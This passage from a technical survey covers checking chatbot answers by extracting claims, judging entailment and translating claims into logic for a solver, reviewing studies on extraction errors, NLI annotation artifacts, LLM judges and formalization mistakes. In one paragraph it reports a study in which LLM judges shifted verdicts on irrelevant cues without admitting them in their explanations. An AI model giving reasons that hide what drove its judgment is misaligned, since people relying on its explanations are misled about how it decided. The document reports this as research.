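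Clustering makes the table understate how many answers are error-free, but other factors make it overstate that number. A rate from plain biographies may not hold for text full of hedges and conditions, and the table doesn't count omissions. If an answer has 25 verifiable elements and an extractor covers each independently with a probability of 87.6%, Claimify's rate, then all 25 reach the list only about 4% of the time. The true share is presumably higher because Claimify drops whole sentences, so its omissions cluster, but many answers would still lose something.

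Some extraction errors don't affect the result. A solver's proof may use only three of 25 extracted claims, and an error in the others matters only if it creates a contradiction. But if one of those three was extracted incorrectly, the proof no longer applies to the answer.

### Whether splitting improves the verdict

Extraction might still be worth its errors if smaller claims are easier to judge. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested this by giving verifiers the same texts both whole and split into smaller claims. Each verifier searched for evidence on every claim, and software combined the scores into a single verdict of supported or unsupported. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing yields about 50%. AlignScore and MiniCheck are specialized verification models.

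| Text | Verifier | Whole text | Split by VeriScore | Split by FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia sentences | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| Short ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| Short ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |
| Long Copilot answers | MiniCheck | 52.2% | 56.9% | 50.7% |
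| Long Copilot answers | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6% | 54.2% | 49.6% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weaker verifiers and longer texts, and to hurt stronger verifiers and short texts. The clearest result is the loss on Wikipedia sentences, where MiniCheck did well without splitting. Several of the gains are small. There were only 184 short ChatGPT answers, so a two-point difference on them reflects only a few answers.

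Splitting an answer into claims can also change which mistakes a verifier makes. FActScore's method produced an average of 58 claims per Copilot answer. GPT-4o-mini approved 84% of supported answers when given them whole but only 17% when given the extracted claims, as one would expect if each extra claim is another chance for an answer to fail. MiniCheck's approval rate for supported answers rose from 23% to 87% with splitting, but it also approved many unsupported answers. The number of claims alone therefore does not determine the outcome.

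Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let A(k) be a verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity k, and let e be the chance that a search for the whole text brings back misleading evidence. The accuracy without splitting is then

A(whole) × (1 − e).

Splitting replaces the whole text with simpler parts, but it adds extraction errors and more searches. If E is the combined chance of an error from either source, the accuracy becomes

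A(parts) × (1 − E).

Suppose that e is 5% and E is 15%. A weak verifier whose accuracy rises from 60% on whole texts to 80% on parts improves from 57% to 68% overall. A strong verifier that goes from 85% to 90% falls from about 81% to 77%. (These numbers are invented. Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms, so the formula explains the pattern but cannot predict where the balance will tip.)

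One experiment tested the effect of complexity by adding the preceding sentences to each Wikipedia sentence. MiniCheck's accuracy on whole texts dropped to 55.5%, and splitting the texts into claims now helped by one point at most. In another experiment, GPT-4o had to split each text into a fixed number of claims. The best number was never higher than the number of sentences in the text, while FActScore's method usually produces many more claims than sentences.

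Hu and colleagues also looked at cases where the verifier judged the whole text correctly but made a mistake once it was split into claims. In some, the extractor had dropped a reason. One sentence said that France had cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistani citizens because of Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron, but the claims mentioned only the cancellations and some deportations. In another case, the text falsely said that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal had founded the World Bank. The extractor returned the claim that Marcos did *not* found it, which is true, so a verifier would approve a false text. When Hu and colleagues gave a model descriptions of such errors and had it revise the lists of claims, FActScore's accuracy on the short ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, close to VeriScore's. Much of the accuracy lost through splitting therefore seems to come from avoidable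 mistakes.

Other studies also disagree about whether splitting helps. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change with GPT-4 as the verifier, at two to four times the cost, and advised against splitting until it brought a clear benefit. *QuanTemp* (2024) found that splitting helped with claims about numbers, especially partly correct ones, because it led to better searches. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Splitting helped when each small claim came with its own evidence, but when every small claim came with the same evidence for the whole text, it brought no gain on two of the test collections and could make results worse. The right claim size also depends on the verifier. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that verifiers performed below their best on claims of the size that standard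 prompts produce, and trained a small model to adjust the size.

Extraction is optional for an evidence checker, and a strong verifier may do better with a short text left whole. A rule checker needs extraction and has less protection against a bad claim. Hu and colleagues combined the scores with a harmonic mean, partly so that a single mistaken judgment would not decide the verdict, but a solver treats every premise as true.

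## Judging whether a claim follows from the text

Claimify's faithfulness score of 99.0% is the share of its claims that GPT-4o classified as following from the text. The score's accuracy therefore depends on how well GPT-4o detects claims that go beyond the text. Researchers have studied this kind of judgment for about two decades under the name natural language inference.

A natural language inference (NLI) problem consists of two texts, the *premise* and the *hypothesis*. A system labels the pair as *entailment*, *contradiction* or, if neither applies, *neutral*. To check an extractor, researchers use the source text as the premise and each claim as the hypothesis.

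### What annotators counted as entailment

Many NLI models were trained on SNLI, a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. About 2,500 online workers read captions of photos they could not see. For each caption, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In the instructions' example, the caption was "Two dogs are running through a field" and the true sentence was "There are animals outdoors". For a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label, and the majority of the five votes became the official label. All five agreed on 58.3% of these pairs.

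Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used nearly the same method for MultiNLI. Its 433,000 pairs draw on ten kinds of text, including travel guides, government reports and telephone calls. The share of unanimous votes was almost identical, at 58.2%.

Workers in both projects were told to use the text and "what you know about the world". This standard is looser than the logical entailment that a solver checks. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) quotes a 2006 definition by Ido Dagan and colleagues, under which a premise entails a hypothesis if people who read the premise would usually conclude that the hypothesis is "most likely true". Annie Zaenen and colleagues had already objected that the task should limit the use of world knowledge and separate strict entailment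 from what a speaker only suggests. Christopher Manning replied that untrained people should judge naturally, because software needs to model the inferences people make in practice. Later datasets mostly followed Manning.

Under the looser standard, a text can "entail" something it never states. One SNLI caption describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the five annotators chose entailment, so that became the official label, although she might have been listening to a podcast or to nothing at all. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) later put the same pair to 100 people for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, and 93 of them chose neutral. Until then, a model that answered neutral would have been marked wrong.

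The same thing can happen with extracted claims. Sentence (3) of the answer about drug D states that the company stopped the trial and the regulator opened an inquiry. Suppose an extractor returns "The regulator opened an inquiry into the trial." Most readers would probably assume the inquiry is about the trial, so an NLI model might label the claim as entailed, and the extractor would get credit for a faithful claim. But the inquiry could be about the company's accounts. If the prescribing rules suspend any drug whose trial is under inquiry, a solver would correctly derive from the extracted claim that nobody may take drug D, which does not follow from the answer.

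In building SNLI, Bowman and colleagues also had workers assume that both sentences in a pair described the same photo. This settles most cases like their example of two sentences about a sinking boat, one placing it in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. As they point out, the two contradict each other only if both are about the same boat. But when an answer discusses two clinical trials, a model trained on SNLI may treat statements about them as if they were about the same trial.

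*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary entailments hold up in a formal proof. A language model translated the premise, explanation and hypothesis of 100 examples into logic, and the proof assistant Isabelle looked for a proof. The examples came from a version of SNLI with human-written explanations. With the best of four models, Isabelle proved only 41 examples at the first attempt. In one failure, the premise had a man and a woman sitting on a park bench, the explanation added that they were at the park, and the hypothesis was "People outside". Isabelle could not derive this because nothing stated that people at a park are outside, a premise no annotator would have thought to write down. After up to ten rounds of revising the explanations, 95 examples passed. Some of the early failures were translation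 errors, so they cannot all be attributed to loose entailment labels.

### Shortcuts in early NLI models

A model could score well on these datasets without comparing the two texts. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the hypothesis. It chose the correct label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, compared with about 34% and 35% for guessing.

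The workers' writing habits had made the labels predictable. To write a false sentence quickly, many added a word such as "nobody" or "never". For a true one, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" and "outdoors", both of which echo the example in the instructions. Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set into pairs their classifier had labeled correctly and pairs it had not. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second.

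Another shortcut, which matters more for claim extraction, is to predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models do this. They built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", and "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept". Four models trained on MultiNLI mostly scored below 10% on the pairs where the shortcut fails, although guessing would give 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, and 49% on clauses that followed "if" or a similar word.

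The training data encouraged models to rely on word overlap. MultiNLI contained 2,158 examples that fit this shortcut and only 261 that went against it. Adding pairs like those in HANS to the training set reduced the problem.

Extracted claims usually repeat the words of their source, so a checker with this weakness would approve nearly all of them. It would accept "Your mother has no heart disease" as a faithful extract from "If your mother has no heart disease, she can take it safely."

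Larger models did not immediately solve this. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an experiment in which GPT-3 did about as well on HANS as the much smaller RoBERTa after both had trained on MultiNLI. Today's language models are far more capable than any of these, but small NLI models remain in use because they take little compute to run. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a verifier whose training data includes MultiNLI.

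### A test on 80 claims

Metropolitansky and Larson compared an NLI model with GPT-4o on 80 claims they had labeled by hand. They drew 20 claims at random from each of the four extraction methods and labeled them without looking at GPT-4o's answers.

The NLI model was a version of RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and two other collections. When its premise was only the source sentence, it disagreed with the human labels on 32 claims, mainly because it rejected claims that the context supported. For example, one source sentence was "However, it was not implemented until 1998", and the claim named the programming language Plankalkül. The name came from the previous sentence, which was not in the premise. Adding the user's question and the surrounding text to the premise reduced the disagreements to 12. But the model can process only 512 tokens at a time, so the longer premises often had to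 be truncated. It also did poorly on claims that combined details from several places.

GPT-4o, with a prompt written for this task, disagreed with the human labels on five claims. It wrongly rejected two, at least one of which summarized several sentences about flamenco. It wrongly accepted three:

- The claim referred to "NASA's Curiosity rover", but the text never mentioned NASA.
- The claim described critics of the Eiffel Tower as "present at the 1889 World's Fair". The text stated only that the tower was built for the fair and that some critics disliked it.
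- The claim stated that brain mapping, immunotherapy and several other technologies could make healthcare more affordable. The text made that prediction only for digital health tools.

The NASA claim is true, and someone following the SNLI instructions might reasonably accept it, but it adds something the text does not state. GPT-4o both extracted and checked the claims, so the knowledge that led it to add "NASA" may also have led it to miss the addition.

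Five errors in 80 is 6%, but with a sample this small, the true error rate could plausibly be from 2% to 14%. Metropolitansky and Larson then used the same prompt to measure failure rates as low as 1%.

### Why the judge cannot confirm a 1% failure rate

Let q be the true share of unfaithful claims. The judge catches a share s of these and wrongly rejects a share f of the faithful ones. The share of all claims it rejects is then

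r = q · s + (1 − q) · f, which gives q = (r − f) / (s − f).

For Claimify, r was 1.0%. The true failure rate depends on the two kinds of error:

| Unfaithful claims caught (s) | Faithful claims wrongly rejected (f) | True failure rate (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 0% | 4.0% |
| 25% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0% |

The 80 labeled claims cannot show which row is right, but they give some reason to worry about s. At the rejection rates GPT-4o produced for the four methods, it would reject about three claims in a sample like this one. Two of its rejections were wrong, which would leave about one correct rejection, against three unfaithful claims that it accepted. On that estimate, it caught one unfaithful claim in four. A judge that accepted every claim without reading it would have made about four errors, one fewer than GPT-4o. (The actual number of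 rejections in the sample may have been higher, which would make GPT-4o look better.)

The comparison between extractors is more reliable. GPT-4o, the judge, rejected 10.9% of DnD's claims, and its errors could explain the ten-point gap between the two methods only if they were distributed very unevenly between them.

Checking claims by hand avoids the judge's errors, but showing that the failure rate is low requires a large sample. Reviewers who find no unfaithful claims in a random sample need about 300 claims to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Even if all 20 Claimify claims in the test were faithful, the upper limit at that confidence would be about 14%. Bouchard and colleagues found one unfaithful claim in 410 in their hand audit, which gives an upper limit of about 1.2%, though their texts were plainer.

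A mixed approach would be to run the judge on every claim, estimate s and f from hand labels, and correct the result with the formula. Estimating s is the hard part because unfaithful claims are rare. At a true rate of 1%, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 claims to find 50 unfaithful ones. They could save time by planting errors in faithful claims, but planted errors may be easier for a judge to catch than real ones.

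### More recent tests of language models as judges

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* compares NLI models with prompted judges on news summaries, some of which contain content the article does not support. When the NLI model compared each whole summary with the whole article, 83% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 52% of the summaries with unsupported content. When it checked extracted claims one at a time against smaller pieces of the article, it caught at least 96% of them, whichever model had extracted the claims. However, only 58% to 64% of its flags were then correct, partly because the method is designed to flag a summary if even one claim is contradicted.

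The prompted judges did worse than the NLI model. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.32 to 0.59, against 0.64 for the NLI model on whole summaries. But these judges were small models from 2024, compressed to run on a home computer, so the result does not carry over to current leading models. Every method did badly on summaries of dialogues. The best combination reached an F1 of 0.36, and more than three-quarters of its flags were false alarms.

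Two broader studies suggest caution about judges in general, although neither is about entailment. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 models and 541,000 judgments. Raw agreement with the reference labels was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance. This matters for extraction because nearly all claims are faithful, so a judge that accepts everything will agree with people most of the time. Models also moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another, so a judge that does well on one kind of text needs to be tested again on another.

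*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added irrelevant cues, such as an answer's source or date, to prompts asking models to compare two answers. The judges often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cue in their explanations. Their reliance on irrelevant cues resembles the older NLI shortcuts, and their failure to mention the cues makes a judge's written reasons weak evidence of how it reached a verdict.

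### When readers disagree

These error rates all treat the human label as correct. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether one correct label exists. They took 500 sentence pairs from five NLI datasets and asked 50 people to rate each pair on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable raters and unclear pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

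If raters disagreed only through carelessness, their ratings for a pair should scatter around a single value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether a statistical model with one cluster of ratings or one that allowed several better predicted ratings they had held back. Most pairs had one cluster, but for 20%, a substantial second group of raters gave a different answer, and the split reappeared in the held-back ratings. For example, raters disagreed over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and whether an event must have happened if someone "confessed that" it did.

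In a second experiment, raters disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 when they saw two words, 0.41 when they saw two sentences that differed in those words, and 0.56 when they saw a full paragraph and a sentence. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski acknowledge that some of this increase may be because long texts are tiring to read. Even so, decontextualization may not make it any clearer to raters whether a claim follows from the text.

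Nie and colleagues collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. They screened workers with test questions and blocked those who did poorly. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. The changed labels make up only about 4% and 5% of the full sets those pairs came from, because the study relabeled only disputed pairs. The NLI models of the time were nearly perfect on pairs where people agreed and barely better than guessing where people were most divided.

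It is hard to predict which sentences will divide people. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) examined the same 3,113 pairs for words such as "not", "every" and "most", which change what follows from a sentence. These words explained only a few percent of the variation in how much people disagreed. One pair with none of them had the premise "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis that some of them are very unhelpful. Of 100 people, 25 chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction.

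Language models also have trouble with texts that divide human annotators. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports how well 13 models agreed with a held-out human annotator. In the studies with more reliable human labels, average agreement was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that people disagreed about. Some apparent judge errors are therefore probably due to real ambiguity in the text.

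Some sentences, then, may have no single correct list of claims. Careful readers would disagree about whether to include "The regulator opened an inquiry into the trial", for example. An extractor's failure rate therefore depends partly on whose labels the researchers use, and if the rate is 1%, a handful of disputed claims could double or halve it. The 20% figure probably overstates the problem for extraction, since most extracted claims stay close to the wording of the text, while NLI hypotheses often introduce something new.

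Pavlick and Kwiatkowski want to keep the disagreement by having models predict the range of answers a population of readers would give, so that whoever uses the result can decide what to do with disputed cases. The models they tested could not do this. BERT's probabilities for the three labels did not match the spread of human answers well, even on pairs where it chose the most popular label. Some disagreement comes from mistakes, which a model should not learn to reproduce. Choi describes VariErr, a dataset of 500 pairs built with a second round of checking to separate mistakes from real differences in interpretation.

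A rule checker can't give a solver a claim that 60% of readers accept, but it can test whether the dispute affects the conclusion. In standard logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. If the conclusion already follows from the undisputed claims, adding the disputed ones won't change that, provided they don't contradict the rest. If the conclusion follows only with a disputed claim, the checker can send that claim to a person. Disagreement between several language models might help identify disputed claims, since models tend to differ from people on the texts that divide people. Readers may be split between two readings, and the reviewer may share only one of them, so the checker should record the reviewer's reading and show it with the verdict.

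## Errors in translating claims into logic

A claim can be translated into the wrong formula even if every reader agrees that it follows from the text. A formula must specify many details that English leaves open, and the translator, usually a language model, fills them in without confirming the intended meaning.

### From a sentence to a formula

Take the claim "Every patient on drug D reported a side effect." A common target language is *first-order logic*, which describes objects, their properties and the relations between them. The translator has three decisions to make:

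1. Which symbols to use. A *constant* names one object, so d can stand for drug D. A *predicate* stands for a property or a relation. Here the translator might choose Patient(x), Takes(x, y), SideEffect(y) and Reported(x, y).
2. Which quantifiers to use, and in what order. "Every" becomes ∀ ("for every"), and "a side effect" becomes ∃ ("there is at least one"). The order determines the *scope* of each quantifier, which is the part of the formula it governs.
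3. How to connect the parts. Being a patient on drug D is a condition, so it goes before an arrow (→, "if … then"). ∧ means "and".

The second decision has two possible outcomes, because the sentence has two readings:

∀x ((Patient(x) ∧ Takes(x, d)) → ∃y (SideEffect(y) ∧ Reported(x, y)))

∃y (SideEffect(y) ∧ ∀x ((Patient(x) ∧ Takes(x, d)) → Reported(x, y)))

In the first formula, each patient reported some side effect, perhaps a headache for one and nausea for another. In the second, all of them reported the same side effect. Most readers would probably choose the first reading, but the grammar allows both. If a rule requires a warning label for any side effect that every patient reports, a solver will conclude from the second formula, but not from the first, that drug D needs a label.

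The choice of symbols also affects what a solver can work out. In their survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) call this choice *ontology extraction* and writing the formula *logical translation*. They give three translations of "Every student passed some exam." The first treats exams as objects and passing as a relation between a student and an exam. The second uses a single predicate, PassedSomeExam(x). The third adds grades and requires a sufficient one. All three can be correct, but the second cannot represent which exam a student passed, and only the third can represent a grade.

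By their definition, a complete translation therefore includes a formula, a list of symbols, a glossary with the meaning of each symbol, and any background facts the symbols depend on, such as that nothing is both a cube and a tetrahedron. Most methods return only the formula and leave people to guess the rest from the symbols' names.

### The mistakes of students, parsers and models

Logic teachers knew about these difficulties long before language models existed. In *An Empirical Study of Errors in Translating Natural Language into Logic* (2008), Barker-Plummer, Cox and colleagues used a very large set of student answers to classify translation errors and find the features of English sentences that often cause them. In a later analysis, *Using edit distance to analyse errors*, Barker-Plummer, Dale and Cox counted 286,000 wrong answers among 2.3 million student translations, or about 12%.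 Those translations used only propositional logic, which has connectives such as "and" and "if" but no quantifiers.

Some of the difficulty seems to come from writing logic rather than from understanding English. *Graphical Revelations* (Etchemendy, Cox and colleagues, 2008) found a different pattern of errors among students who drew what a sentence described instead of writing a formula.

Researchers also tried to automate the task through *semantic parsing*, which converts a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning. In the classic approach, a dictionary pairs each word with a small piece of a formula, and grammar rules join the pieces. Such a parser is consistent, but it handles only the kinds of sentences its rules cover. This approach produced Text2log, a collection of about 100,000 sentences with their formulas. In their survey, Brunello and colleagues describe the formulas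 as correct by construction and the English as limited and heavily based on templates.

*Capturing a Taxonomy of Failures During Automatic Interpretation of Questions* (2007) catalogues the errors that systems in the Halo Project made when translating real English questions into representations that a reasoning program could use. Unlike those systems, language models accept almost any sentence, but they also return a formula for almost any sentence, whether or not the formula is a good one.

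The table gives an example of each main type of error. The cat and turtle examples come from *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025), and the program comes from *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The examples about drug D are invented.

| Error | English | Faulty translation | Result |
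|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong connective | Tom likes every cat that is red | ∀x (Cat(x) ∧ Red(x) ∧ Likes(tom, x)) | Everything in existence is a red cat that Tom likes |
| Wrong quantifier | A turtle has a shell and can swim | ∃x (Turtle(x) ∧ Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x)) | One such turtle is enough |
| Wrong direction | Patients can take drug D only if their kidneys are healthy | ∀x (HealthyKidneys(x) → CanTake(x, d)) | Healthy kidneys are sufficient, whatever else is wrong |
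| Wrong scope | Every patient on drug D reported a side effect | The second formula in the previous section, where the writer meant the first | All patients had the same side effect |
| Wrong predicate | The program increases x by one | x = x + 1 | A number equals itself plus one, which is impossible |
| Dropped condition | Adults can take drug D unless they are pregnant | ∀x (Adult(x) → CanTake(x, d)) | Pregnancy no longer matters |
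| Missing background premise | The user's mother takes drug D, so she takes a blood-pressure drug | Formulas for both statements, but no rule that drug D is a blood-pressure drug | The conclusion does not follow |

Connectives are easy to get wrong because English mostly leaves them implicit. "Every" normally goes with → and "some" with ∧. A translator might mistakenly use → with "some" and write ∃x (Turtle(x) → (Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x))). This formula is true if the world contains anything that is not a turtle, because logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true.

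Translating mathematical statements leads to similar problems. In *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), two Lean experts reviewed 100 translations written by models and found six common types of error. Three arise before the model writes a formula, when it misunderstands the problem, gets a concept wrong, or loses or adds a condition. The other three arise during the writing, when the model picks the wrong Lean object, omits or confuses types (such as whole and real numbers), or gets the logical structure wrong, for example by stating only one direction of an "if and only if".

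One problem is to find the lowest cost of at least 550 donuts, which are sold in dozens at $7.49 per dozen. Kimina-Autoformalizer, a model built for this kind of translation, applied that price to each donut. Under its formula, the cheapest order costs $4,134.48 instead of $344.54.

### Measured error rates

Li and colleagues provide one of the few hand counts of translated reasoning. Their tool, LORIS, helps prove that C programs behave correctly. When a proof attempt fails, a model writes out its reasoning in English, a model translates the steps into implications, and a solver checks each one. In one case, the model's reasoning stated that a counter j equals m + 1 when a loop ends, although its stated facts only guaranteed that j is greater than m. The solver rejected (j > m) → (j = m + 1), which identified the faulty step for the model.

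Li and colleagues then read all 108 translated steps from ten randomly chosen runs with GPT-4.1 and judged 90 of them (83.3%) correct. Only two runs had no errors. Some faulty steps repeated the overall goal where the English only split the problem into cases. Others confused a change to a variable with an equation, as in the table, or left out a limit that the reasoning had already established for a variable.

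This text was about numbers and a few program variables, so it was more precise than most chatbot answers. The errors also did little damage, because LORIS accepts a result only after a separate tool has checked it against the program. A mistranslation can waste time but cannot get a wrong result accepted. A checker for chatbot answers usually has no second test like this, because it has only the formulas to work with.

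Automatic scoring gives lower figures for mathematics. Wu and colleagues count a Lean translation as correct if software can prove that it and the reference statement imply each other. Their best model passed on the first attempt for 40.5% of problems in one benchmark and 26.7% in another, compared with 22.6% and 24.7% for OpenAI's o3-pro. No model reached 10% on a benchmark of combinatorics problems, many of which involve real-world situations. The test can reject a correct translation if the software fails to find a proof, but a stronger prover, tried on 320 statements, accepted only three more. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

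Models translate sentences into logic much better when they are given the symbols to use. Brunello and colleagues (2025) gave models a sentence together with a list of predicates and constants and the meaning of each. A solver then checked whether the model's formula was equivalent to the reference. To rule out memorized answers, they also had the models pick the right formula from a set in which the others differed by one connective, quantifier or negation. Four general-purpose models, including the fairly small GPT-4o-mini, performed strongly. Much of the remaining difficulty may therefore lie in choosing the symbols and in sentences that have no single correct reading.

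Translating a question into logic can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the text. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared models that answered questions directly with models that wrote a program for a solver. With the solver, accuracy rose by as much as 34.8% on ProofWriter, whose questions closely resemble symbolic logic, but fell by as much as 44.5% on FOLIO, a set of short stories that experts wrote in more natural English. The solver follows rules reliably in both cases, so the loss on FOLIO presumably comes from the translation.

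### Sensitivity to wording

Two sentences with the same meaning should produce equivalent formulas. Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, tested how much wording matters. They had GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet restate mathematical problems in English, then had both models translate the original and restated versions into formal statements. The table shows how often the first Lean statement *compiled*, meaning Lean accepted it as well formed.

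| Translating model | Original wording | GPT-4o-mini's wording | Claude's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.7% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.5% | 45.3% | 47.2% |

Restating the problems helped one model and slightly hurt the other. The effect may not be due to wording alone, because the models wrote the new versions from the formal statements and may have spelled out details that the original English left implicit. Compilation rates also do not measure how often the formula's meaning changed. The study does establish that a chatbot could express the same advice in two ways and have only one reach the solver in usable form.

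The same sentence can be translated into different formulas. Ganguly and colleagues collected several different translations of "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed," which leaves open whether math students have to work hard too. If they do, the condition for success is (Math ∨ Physics) ∧ WorksHard, where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Otherwise, it is Math ∨ (Physics ∧ WorksHard), and math students will succeed even if they don't work hard.

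### When the vocabulary has no symbol

The translator in a rule checker should not invent symbols freely, because the company's rules already use a fixed set. Suppose the rules for drug D contain the predicate HeartDisease, and a chatbot's answer mentions that the user's mother has an irregular heartbeat. The translator has three options, none of which produces an error message. It could use HeartDisease, which may be medically wrong, drop the information, or create the predicate IrregularHeartbeat, which appears in no rule, so the solver can conclude nothing from it.

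Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *NEUROSTAR* when they translated Virginia's driving laws into *temporal logic* for use with self-driving cars. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary connectives. Its basic symbols are labels for statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the car has stopped". No list of labels existed for the driving code, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the laws and write one with 352 entries.

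NeuroSTAR has several models translate each law into a formula, finds sequences of events on which the formulas disagree, and uses a model to determine which of those sequences the law allows. The translating models then revise their formulas. This method often captured the structure of a law well. For example, one section requires drivers to pull over for an emergency vehicle and stay there until it has passed, unless an officer directs otherwise, and the formula kept both the "until" and the "unless".

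Saha and colleagues observed that the main limitation was the list of labels. Virginia's law on aggressive driving covers speeding, following too closely, ignoring lane markings and other behavior. The system translated all of it as "always not ego_aggressive_driving", where "ego" is the car under test. A monitor using this formula cannot detect that a tailgating car is breaking the law unless tailgating is separately classified as aggressive. The translations also often omitted distances, speeds and named roads because no labels existed for them.

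No reference formulas existed for these laws, so people judged the formulas. For each one, they looked at a short sequence of events that broke the formula and decided whether the sequence also broke the law. The formulas passed for 89 of 106 laws, or 83.9%. The aggressive-driving formula would presumably pass this test, since a car that drives aggressively does break the law. Saha and colleagues point out that passing is necessary but not sufficient for a formula to be correct.

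A longer list of labels would help, but it would also give the translator more near-synonyms to confuse, and each new label would need rules connecting it to the others. Researchers have few ways to tell whether a list is good. In their survey, Brunello and colleagues found no work that directly measures the quality of the chosen symbols. Studies usually treat a correct formula as evidence that its symbols were adequate.

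### What published accuracy scores measure

GPT-4 scored about 52% on FOLIO without worked examples, and about 80% on MALLS, another test of translation into first-order logic. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the tests measure different things.

For FOLIO, a solver receives a model's formulas for a whole story and a conclusion, and the translation counts as correct if the solver reaches the right verdict. A story with one wrong formula can therefore score the same as one with only wrong formulas. Wrong formulas can also lead to the right verdict by accident.

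MALLS compares each formula with a reference by treating every predicate as a variable that is either true or false. The score is the share of true/false combinations on which the two formulas agree. Brunello and colleagues (2025) show how this scoring fails on the sentence "Every country located in EU is an EU country." A translation that uses CountryInEU(x) in place of Country(x) ∧ InEU(x) is reasonable, but it agrees with the reference on seven of eight combinations and scores 0.875. A translation that replaces "every" with "some" gets a perfect score because the method ignores quantifiers.

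The reference formulas are unreliable too. GPT-4 wrote the MALLS sentences and formulas, and people checked the 1,000 pairs in the test set. The checkers' guidelines allowed either quantifier when a sentence had no explicit "every" or "some", and listed the turtle formula in the table above as correct. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), by the same research group, reports errors in 42.5% of the FOLIO validation set and 42% of the MALLS test annotations it examined. Correcting them changed models' measured performance by up to 23 percentage points. If a test required strict equivalence and 42% of its references were wrong, a model that made no mistakes would score 58%.

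Datasets that pair sentences with temporal logic formulas also have flaws. Before testing NeuroSTAR, Saha and colleagues audited four existing datasets and removed 154 sentence-formula pairs, or 48.43% of the total. Of these, 76 were test items that also appeared in the training data, 60 had more than one reasonable reading, and 18 had wrong or trivial formulas or did not fit the version of temporal logic they used. They also reworded seven sentences in which "there" could refer to either of two places.

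One instruction told a robot to go first to one place, then to a second place and stay there, which leaves it unclear whether the robot may pass through the second place before reaching the first. The reference formulas consistently allowed this, although Saha and colleagues argue that the word "first" suggests otherwise. A method that learns from the training data can learn this convention and score well without understanding English better. The table shows accuracy on two datasets with and without the ambiguous items. AdaRule is an earlier method that learns from training data, and the prompting method gives a model five examples.

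| Method | ConfoNL, with ambiguous items | ConfoNL, without | SynthNL, with ambiguous items | SynthNL, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaRule | 77.6% | 88.1% | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| Prompting with five examples | 86.2% | 93.4% | 76.5% | 97.4% |
| NeuroSTAR | 87.8% | 96.4% | 75.8% | 100.0% |

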